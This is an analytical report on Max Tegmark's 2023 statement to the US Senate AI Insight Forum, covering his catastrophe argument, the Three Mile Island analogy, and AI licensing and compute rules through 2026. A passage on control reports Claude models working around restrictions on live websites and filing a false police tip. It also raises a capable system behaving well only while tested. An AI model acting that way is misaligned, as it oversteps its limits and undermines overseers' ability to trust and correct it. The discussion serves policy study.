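# Max Tegmark's written statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum (October 2023)

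## What was the statement, and which Senate forum received it?

The *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) is a five-page policy paper that the physicist Max Tegmark wrote for a closed meeting of the United States Senate on 24 October 2023. Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He mainly argues that the country can have nearly all the expected benefits of artificial intelligence without building systems too capable for anyone to control, and that good innovation in AI depends on firm regulation. He makes five requests of Congress, including licences for powerful systems and money for safety research.

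### The AI Insight Forums

The meeting was the second of nine AI Insight Forums, where senators met with invited experts between September and December 2023. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, hosted the forums with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

Congress normally gathers expert advice through committee hearings, but Schumer thought hearings would not be enough for AI. He explained why in a June 2023 speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. At a hearing, witnesses read opening statements, and then each member asks questions for five minutes, often on a different issue from the last member. Schumer feared that AI would have changed into something else by the time Congress acted on what it learned that way. Congress also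 had little past AI legislation to build on, and even experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. So he wanted developers, critics, union leaders and academics to argue with each other at one table, though the committees would still write the bills.

In May 2024, the four hosts published their conclusions as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group and gave a further reason, that AI does not fall neatly under any single committee. They described themselves as moderators and counted more than 150 experts across the nine forums.

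Neither the press nor the public could attend, which drew complaints from the start. Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press, that more than 65 senators attended the first session. They listened to 22 guests, including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, but could not ask them questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the closed doors a "terrible precedent".

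Participants also filed written statements, which the Senate put online. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, recalls that the organisers of the December forum on catastrophic risk asked for written statements of up to five pages in advance. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.) Much of the other public information about the sessions comes from the senators' published remarks and from attendees who talked to reporters afterwards. Tegmark's paper is therefore good evidence of what he wanted from Congress but much weaker evidence of what he said in the room.

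### The second forum

Tegmark had little time to speak, because the October forum lasted only three hours, half as long as the first, and had 21 guests. Each would have had less than nine minutes even if no senator spoke. Attendees told VentureBeat that around 20 senators and 60 Senate staff were there for at least part of it. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* put the number of experts at 23, but Miller names 21 people, and VentureBeat and TIME also give 21.

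The guests included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr and the chief executives of the payments company Stripe and the AI developer Cohere. The president of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, also attended, as did an official of the AFL-CIO union federation and several academics, two of whom had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House.

Schumer's theme was innovation, which he divided into "transformational" and "sustainable" kinds. He explained the terms to the Senate the week before, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Upcoming Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*. Transformational innovation meant new cures, better education, a safer food supply and stronger national security. Sustainable innovation meant guardrails to reduce AI's risks, including the chance that the technology "becomes unmanageable or worse". That last risk made Tegmark's subject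 a small part of the agenda, but Axios (2023) reported that the second forum focused on the need for more federal research money.

### October, not December

The statement is headed "AI Insight Forum: Innovation, October 24, 2023" both on FLI's website and in the Senate's copy, *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023). The Working Group's report links to it under the October forum, and reporters from TIME, Axios and the Washington Examiner all quoted Tegmark on the October 24 session. FLI's press release from the following May, *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (Tegmark, 2024), also places his participation in October.

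The statement is easy to misdate because a later forum seems a better match. The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", which suits a paper about human extinction better than "innovation" does. The Working Group's report gives that forum a milder name, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". Schumer had planned the two as separate conversations from the beginning, and his June list of topics had separate entries for AI innovation and doomsday scenarios.

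Tegmark is not among the 17 participants whom Miller and the Working Group name for the December forum, or on the list from Senator Schumer's office, *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. His absence is unsurprising because the hosts rarely invited anyone twice. Miller counted only two people who spoke at more than one forum. One was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The attendee lists suggest that the other was Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, who attended both the October and December sessions. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists who were lead signatories of FLI's best-known letter, took part in December.

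### The Future of Life Institute and the pause letter

Tegmark co-founded FLI, which has done policy research, advocacy, grantmaking and public education since 2014. In 2017 it coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for developing AI responsibly. VentureBeat noted that FLI had received money from the effective altruism movement, a network of donors and researchers who try to work out how to do the most good. FLI told VentureBeat that it had taken no funding from the movement since 2020.

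Most people who had heard of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) by October 2023 knew it from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), its open letter of 22 March. The "pause letter" asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and the most capable then available. The letter asked the laboratories to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules, with outside experts to audit them. If the laboratories would not pause quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed.

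Tegmark uses part of his first page to correct a misreading of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. He complains that many headlines left out a sentence from the letter: "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". The letter asked developers to step back from the race to ever-larger and less predictable models and work on making existing ones safer and more reliable. The institute had already tried to clear this up nine days after the letter was published, in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which ruled out any ban on AI research as a whole or on products already on the market.

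Despite Tegmark's correction, Schumer (2023), the host, still recalled a letter calling for "a six-month pause on AI development" in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, his remarks at the start of the December forum. Tegmark's distinction is fair, and it matters for how one reads his paper, because a person who wanted all AI work stopped would have had little to offer a meeting on innovation. It would have reassured the few companies at the frontier less, because training the next, larger model was central to their business.

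FLI has since kept to the narrower target. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

### A safety paper written for an innovation meeting

Most of what Tegmark asked for in October was already in the pause letter. Its signatories had called for a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for technical safety research. The word "innovation" does not appear in the letter, but it is in three of the four section headings of the October paper, and the first of the paper's five requests is to prevent catastrophes "that could derail innovation". Tegmark seems to have adapted his reasons to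 the theme of the meeting much more than he adapted his demands.

The first of those reasons is that Tegmark defines innovation as new ideas that make life better, so a more powerful system does not count as innovation merely because it is more powerful. The second is historical, and suggests that regulators can protect an industry from an accident that would end it. Americans got safe air travel and a world-leading drug industry, he writes, under the oversight of the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration. By contrast, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which he blames partly on weak oversight, the country authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years.

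Tegmark's definition does not prove much, because anyone who includes "beneficial" in the meaning of innovation will conclude that innovation requires safety. His argument depends on the nuclear comparison, which is a claim about how industries and the public behave after a disaster and could persuade even a senator who doesn't care about his definition.

Schumer, the forum's host, had already made part of this argument. He warned in June that if people did not believe AI innovation was safe, the lack of guardrails could "stifle or even halt innovation altogether". Tegmark applied this premise to far larger dangers than job losses or election misinformation.

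Bourgon's paper for the December forum makes a similar case without the innovation theme. It proposes some of the same measures as Tegmark's statement, including a federal power to license the most advanced AI development. But Bourgon says in the opening summary that smarter-than-human AI will escape human control if it is built with anything like present understanding, and later calls extinction the most likely outcome. Tegmark also raises extinction, but on his second page, after assuring the senators that he does not think AI is inherently bad.

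### Terms in the statement

Tegmark sorts AI into three classes. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does one task or works in one field. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including some nobody designed it for. For example, the language model behind a chatbot can translate, write code and compose a poem. Tegmark thinks people can keep such systems under control even when they match the brightest humans. He calls the third class "uncontrollable AI", by which he means superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

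Compute can mean either the hardware used for an AI system, which in practice is large numbers of specialised chips, or the number of operations that hardware performs while training or running a model. Tegmark's proposals cover both, since he wants people to register when they buy or rent large amounts of hardware and when they carry out a large training run. Regulators like to use compute to oversee AI because, as Bourgon points out, advanced hardware is expensive and hard to obtain, and developers cannot easily build a leading system without it.

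Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. A developer who publishes the weights cannot take them back, so Tegmark wants that risk assessed before any release.

Licensing, his boldest request, means that nobody may build or release a given kind of system without a regulator's prior approval. Registration, by contrast, only requires the developer to tell the government what it is doing. Liability is the legal responsibility to pay for harm that one's product or conduct causes, and courts normally apply it after the harm has happened. The day after the forum, FLI and the advocacy group Encode Justice published an open letter with "AI Licensing" in its title.

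Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. This rule fits chatbots badly because the user supplies the prompt but the company's model writes the answer. Tegmark asks Congress to make clear that the shield does not cover what an AI system generates, even when someone else wrote the prompt.

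## Why did Tegmark warn of catastrophe, and does the argument hold?

Tegmark spreads the case for alarm over several paragraphs of the statement. It is easier to test as a list of steps:

1. AI comes in three classes: narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems, and uncontrollable systems, also known as superintelligence.
2. The first two classes can deliver nearly all the benefits of AI that anyone has so far conceived.
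3. The leading companies nevertheless aim to build the third.
4. Their own executives accept that it could kill everyone.
5. They carry on because investment and profit go to whoever builds the most powerful system.
6. Nobody has to build it.
7. So nobody should build it until people know how to keep it in check.

Most of the evidence Tegmark quotes concerns steps 3 to 5, which are about the companies. His conclusion depends at least as much on steps 1, 2 and 6, for which he offers much less evidence.

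### The evidence of danger

Tegmark quotes a May 2023 blog post to show what the companies want. In it, OpenAI argued that governments would struggle to prevent superintelligence, which it called "inherently part of the technological path we are on". He then quotes a January 2023 interview to show that the companies know the danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in it that the bad case is "like, lights out for all of us". Tegmark also cites a May 2023 public statement in which Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and more than 350 other people working on AI agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

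These quotations were worth presenting to senators who might have thought only campaigners worried about extinction, but they don't show how likely extinction is. Altman was describing a worst case, and people can reasonably prioritize a small risk if the harm would be large enough. Although the executives shared Tegmark's fear, they drew a different conclusion and kept building AI.

Tegmark does not explain how a superintelligent system would come to kill people. The closest he gets is a comparison with recommender algorithms, which choose what social media users see next. Companies designed these algorithms to hold people's attention. By his account, they unexpectedly favoured negative emotion, polarisation and fabricated news, and America's adversaries exploited this. He expects uncontrollable AI to produce similar mismatches between what developers ask for and what they get, with worse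 consequences.

The comparison with recommenders is decent evidence for step 5 but poor evidence for extinction. Companies could have retuned or switched off their recommenders at any time, with no resistance from the systems, but had a commercial reason not to. Recommenders are also narrow AI, Tegmark's first class, so the example gives some reason to worry about the systems he wants to keep. He treats the harm to mental health as settled but cites no studies of it.

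Step 6 directly contradicts OpenAI's post. Tegmark answers that market incentives cause the race, which implies that laws could slow it. That is plausible for American companies, but all five of his proposals are for the federal government, which cannot license laboratories in China. He told the Washington Examiner that he worried about China using AI to attack Taiwan or the United States, but thought superintelligence built in America deserved equal concern. He tells people who worry about losing to China that a country that "won" the race to build uncontrollable AI would still risk its own security and possibly the human species. That argument should persuade any government that believes superintelligence is uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it will keep going, so a lot depends on whether Tegmark is right that it can't be controlled.

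### What makes a system uncontrollable?

Tegmark writes that because superintelligent systems so far outstrip people, they "by definition cannot be understood or effectively controlled". This confuses a definition with a claim about the world, that a large enough gap in ability makes control impossible. The claim might well be true, but it needs evidence. A regulator can't use a definition to determine whether a particular system will obey its operators.

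Tegmark himself does not rule out that people could control such AI. He would refuse licences for uncontrollable AI only until people are "absolutely certain" that they can control it, a condition that would make no sense if control were impossible by definition.

Measuring ability and control separately seems more useful. For ability, testers would compare a system with the best people across a very wide range of work, including work with no answer key. For control, they would check whether the system stops when told to and whether it obeys restrictions that get in the way of its goal. They would also measure how well its overseers can predict its behaviour in new situations, and how quickly they notice when their predictions are wrong. A system that kept failing the control tests would be uncontrolled, however intelligent it was. Passing them would be weaker evidence of control, because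 a very capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted.

Anthropic published some evidence of this kind in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

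The report supports Tegmark's worry but weakens his classification. Claude is not superintelligent, so it belongs in the class he calls controllable, yet Anthropic lost some control of it. The failures were small, and Anthropic could still cut off access once it found them. These incidents can't show whether anyone could do that with a much more capable system, which is the question Tegmark cares about.

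### Can people understand these systems?

Tegmark also defines a superintelligent system as one that nobody could understand. Much of his research at MIT is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI systems' inner workings to learn how and why they behave as they do. He told the senators there was "still much work to be done" before anyone could reliably understand and predict even the most advanced systems of 2023.

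One obstacle was that individual neurons, the small computing units in a network, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so unrelated concepts share them. They therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first.

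In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the wider theory as a working hypothesis.

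Research on language models suggests the same. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the learned features researchers had been using instead. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done in an Anthropic fellowship programme, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

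There are two reasons to be cautious about this. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, a word or piece of a word, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So each part may be interpretable, but the larger models have more parts to interpret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the Goodfire techniques work on the laboratories' own models, whose architectures are secret.

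The practical results are also mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in altered models, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 poses a problem for Tegmark's definition, because it suggests that opacity depends partly on design and need not grow with ability. But interpreting a neuron falls far short of predicting what an AI agent will do over several days of work. Tegmark's 2023 description of the work still to be done remains true.

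### Does anyone need more powerful systems?

Tegmark uses both a strong and a weak version of step 2. In the strong version, "the current generation of AI systems" (in October 2023, GPT-4 and its rivals) can already deliver nearly all the benefits so far conceived, with several decades of accelerating growth, if people keep optimising these systems and finding new uses for them. He attributes this claim to "experts" without naming any, and the Senate's copy of the statement has no footnotes.

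That version has not held up well. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down, producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. GPT-4 could do nothing comparable, and Tegmark had listed "new avenues for scientific discovery" among the benefits he wanted.

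The weak version, that nobody needs superintelligence, is much easier to defend. Tegmark's second class includes systems that exceed the brightest human minds in some fields, so a superhuman mathematician can still count as controllable general-purpose AI, and the proof becomes an example of spectacular science without superintelligence. This is a fair reply, but it gives up the claim that the systems of 2023 were enough. It also leaves the boundary vague, since Tegmark does not say how many fields a system may master before it moves into the third class. Nor does he say how to classify 10,000 agents working together, which people might be unable to supervise even if they could supervise each one alone.

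Tegmark later seems to have narrowed the kinds of AI he would accept. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports a talk in which he recommended "tool AI", meaning powerful systems for specific problems such as curing diseases. He called artificial general intelligence "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". Nextgov defined that term as smarter-than-human AI that can do virtually all tasks, so he was opposing something similar to what he had opposed in 2023. But in his Senate statement he had been willing to accept general-purpose systems as capable as the brightest people, which is a broader category than tools for specific problems.

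### The Three Mile Island analogy

Tegmark blames the 1979 accident for a "near-complete shuttering" of the American nuclear industry. Official records support parts of his account and contradict others.

The accident began when a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. President Carter appointed an investigative commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In *The Need for Change* (1979), the Kemeny Commission found that operators worried about overfilling the system had cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the core uncovered for long periods.

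Tegmark is nearly right that engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had identified the design fault and that the company failed to tell its customers. A senior engineer there had seen operators wrongly interfere with emergency cooling during a 1977 incident at another plant. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, he urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. However, his warning was about the operators' mistake more than the valve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also failed to notify the plants' owners after one of its officials pointed out the same danger in January 1978.

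The plant already had a federal licence and a specialised regulator, which complicates the lesson for AI. The Kemeny Commission found, as Tegmark says, that the operators' training was badly deficient. But it also called for fundamental changes in the NRC's attitudes and warned that "regulations alone cannot assure safety". It thought the sheer volume and complexity of the existing rules could make plants less safe. A licensing law for AI would not by itself produce a regulator that heeds warnings.

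Tegmark is on weaker ground when he blames the accident for the industry's decline. These figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a report by the federal government's energy statistics agency:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Operable reactors at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 57 |
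| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 69 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 78 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 112 |

Orders had collapsed four years before the accident, and buyers had cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978. Victor Gilinsky, then an NRC commissioner, put most of the blame on oil prices in his January 1980 essay *The impact of Three Mile Island*. The price rise of 1973 and 1974 had roughly halved the yearly growth in electricity use, so utilities needed fewer new power stations. They cut nuclear orders first because those tended to be the most recent.

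The industry did not shut down afterwards either. The NRC stopped granting operating licences for a time, but issued 51 full-power licences between 1980 and 1996. One of those plants, Shoreham on Long Island, closed within months. Nuclear electricity output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990 as companies finished reactors they had already started.

Tegmark is right that new construction stopped for more than 30 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued two construction permits in 1979 and gave its next approval on 9 February 2012, for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves construction of first nuclear units in 30 years* (2012). However, the NRC received no applications for construction permits after 1978, according to its short history of its own work, and the Energy Information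 Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* records none for the new combined construction and operating licences until 2007. Tegmark's phrase "no new nuclear power plants were authorized" could therefore misleadingly suggest that regulators were turning applicants away.

The accident still damaged public support for nuclear power. The same history cites a survey in which, for the first time, more people opposed building new reactors than favoured it. Gilinsky thought the accident's main effect on the public debate was to shift the burden of proof onto those who said nuclear power was safe. Tegmark wants Congress to put that burden on AI developers before an accident happens. His opponents can also use the records, because the NRC's historians describe the complexity of licensing as a major deterrent to new plants. The owners of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire applied for a construction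 permit in 1973 and waited until 1990 for an operating licence.

The Three Mile Island accident probably deepened and prolonged a slump in the nuclear industry that had other causes. It gives AI companies reasonable grounds to fear a loss of public trust, especially since the radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. It has little bearing on extinction, which would leave no industry to protect.

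### Superintelligence within three years

On the day of the forum, Tegmark told the Washington Examiner that he was convinced superintelligence could arrive within three years, according to the reporter's paraphrase. That period ended on 24 October 2026, and no known system is superintelligent in his sense. Two years into the period, he was still warning about superintelligence as a future danger when he spoke to the public radio programme The World for *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025).

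Tegmark said that it could arrive, not that it would, so the fact that it didn't does not prove him wrong. The outcome is still some evidence about how likely it was. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance at 50 per cent and another at 5 per cent. The first gave what actually happened a 50 per cent chance and the second gave it 95 per cent, so the outcome favours the second by a little less than two to one. That should move an undecided person somewhat towards the sceptic, but Tegmark's own forecast can't be scored this way because he gave the newspaper no probability.

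## What did he ask Congress to require, and how far has the law gone?

Tegmark asked Congress for licences for powerful AI systems, registration of computing power backed by security standards, a central regulator, liability for developers, and money for safety research. By December 2026, Congress had passed no law creating the licences, register, regulator or liability. Three states had adopted some of the checks he wanted, and the Trump administration, without a licensing law, had temporarily kept powerful models from the public.

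### Licences

The licence that Tegmark proposed would cover highly capable general-purpose AI, as well as narrow systems meant for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. It involves four checks:

1. Before training, evaluators examine the developer's safety and security plans.
2. Before release, independent auditors assess the finished system's risks, reliability and ethical problems.
3. The auditors also consider what could happen if the developer published the model weights, and the licence limits who may have them.
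4. After release, monitoring and reporting of problems continue for the life of the system.

The developer has to prove that the system is fit for release. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system can't be released, whereas a regulator who had to prove danger would have to allow its release.

This closely follows American drug regulation, which Tegmark held up as an example. A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people, supply evidence from controlled trials before selling it, and report side effects afterwards. But drug trials are informative because the patients in them resemble those who will later take the drug, whereas people will use a general-purpose AI model for things no auditor thought of. Speed is another difficulty, because the FDA's target for a standard review is about ten months, longer than leading AI companies usually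 wait between releasing models.

Aviation, his other example, shows how hard it is to keep an audit independent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work because they know the aircraft best. It did so for the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would face the same shortage of outside experts, and it would probably be worse.

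Tegmark sets two standards for the licence. Most systems would qualify if their benefits outweighed their risks and they posed no "undue risk" to individuals or society. Uncontrollable AI would have to meet his "absolutely certain" test before anyone could develop it.

Regulators know how to apply something like the first standard. Even the FAA's strict rule for airliners allows some risk, since it requires that catastrophic failures be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that risk from data on parts and systems. No amount of testing could make anyone absolutely certain about a superintelligent system, so the second standard amounts to a ban with no defined end. The conditions in FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence are more usable because people could at least measure scientific agreement and public support, though they might argue about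 which scientists to count.

The stricter standard also requires someone to classify a system before it exists. Tegmark doesn't say who would do this, although his central regulator is the obvious candidate. Developers can forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's average prediction error, but they can't infer from this which abilities will appear. A regulator could use the planned amount of compute as a rough guide, or test the model at intervals during training and stop the run if the model crossed an agreed threshold. The tests seem more promising, but they would require skilled inspectors with access to the laboratory.

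Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried another approach in September 2026 with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Any list of traits broad enough to stop superintelligence early risks banning products that people already use.

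Model weights raise a constitutional problem too. A licence has to restrict publication in advance because developers lose control of the weights once they are out, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. But advance restrictions on speech are especially hard to justify under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download.

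### Licensing without a licensing law

President Trump rejected licensing in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, with the help of a classified test of their cyber abilities. Section 3(c) says that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says this clause ruled out "an FDA for AI", an idea that had been circulating in Washington for weeks.

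FLI replied the next day through Anthony Aguirre, by then its president and chief executive. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), he called the order an important step but wanted a mandatory review before release, with the government able to block any system that posed an "unacceptable national security risk". This proposal is narrower than Tegmark's 2023 request, which also covered harm to individuals and society and put the burden of proof on the developer. Aguirre probably chose the argument most likely to persuade this White House, because FLI has not generally softened its position. In September 2026 its policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

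On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This led Anthropic to withdraw both from public use until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the ban on foreigners using Fable 5 as "chaotic". On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying publicly that the government had asked it to do so. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

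In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that this amounts to licensing. He says no single step creates such a system, but together the steps let the president set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when a model can be released to the public. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

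OpenAI held back a product until the government agreed to its release, and "de facto licensing" is a fair description of that. The arrangement otherwise has little in common with Tegmark's proposal. It has no public standard, no independent auditor, and no way for a developer to know what evidence would be enough. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the "worst version" of a licensing regime and suggested that the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude mattered more than the model's dangers. Conner also distrusts the administration's motives, but accepts that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders have little chance of settling the question while the rules remain secret.

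### The bills and the state laws

The federal bill closest to Tegmark's proposed licence is the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

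The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office describes a system that would license auditors instead of models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organisation. It would assess whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is close to Tegmark's ordinary standard, but a developer would not have to meet it before releasing a model.

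The Secretary of Commerce would have to find in writing that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before ordering it stopped. The order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, would last 45 days. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas Tegmark would put the burden of proof on the developer. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, so the bill would also limit improvised interventions like the one in June.

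States have moved faster than Congress, mainly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has come closest to Tegmark's second check by requiring annual independent audits of large developers.

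| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Approval needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's licence | Proposal from 2023 | Independent audit of each system | Yes |
| Trump's June order | In force | Voluntary government access | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | None required | No |
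| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | No |

These state laws may not last. In December 2025, Trump ordered White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new requirements on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary from Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets.

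### Compute and security

Tegmark wanted binding cybersecurity standards for advanced AI developers, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. He asked for compute registration to support these standards. The government would use the register of hardware and training runs to learn whose security to inspect and whom to call in an emergency.

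Six days after the forum, President Biden ordered something similar. His executive order of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports on three things:

- **Models.** Developers had to report training plans, safety test results and how they protected their weights. Until Commerce set its own criteria, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.
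- **Hardware.** Owners had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, if fast networking linked its machines within one data centre.
- **Foreign customers.** Commerce was to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreigners who rented their machines to train large models with potential for cyberattacks.

The order established much of the register Tegmark wanted, but it only required developers to describe their security, not to meet a security standard. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

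Although the order is no longer in force, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use its 10^26 figure. So does a Senate bill, summarised in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, that would create compulsory federal testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A cluster just large enough to fall under Biden's hardware rule would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and 29 days at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed.

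Almost every model in 2023 was below that threshold, and lawmakers expected the most capable systems to cross it as they grew. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had not crossed it. Anthropic had trained them with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in ability.

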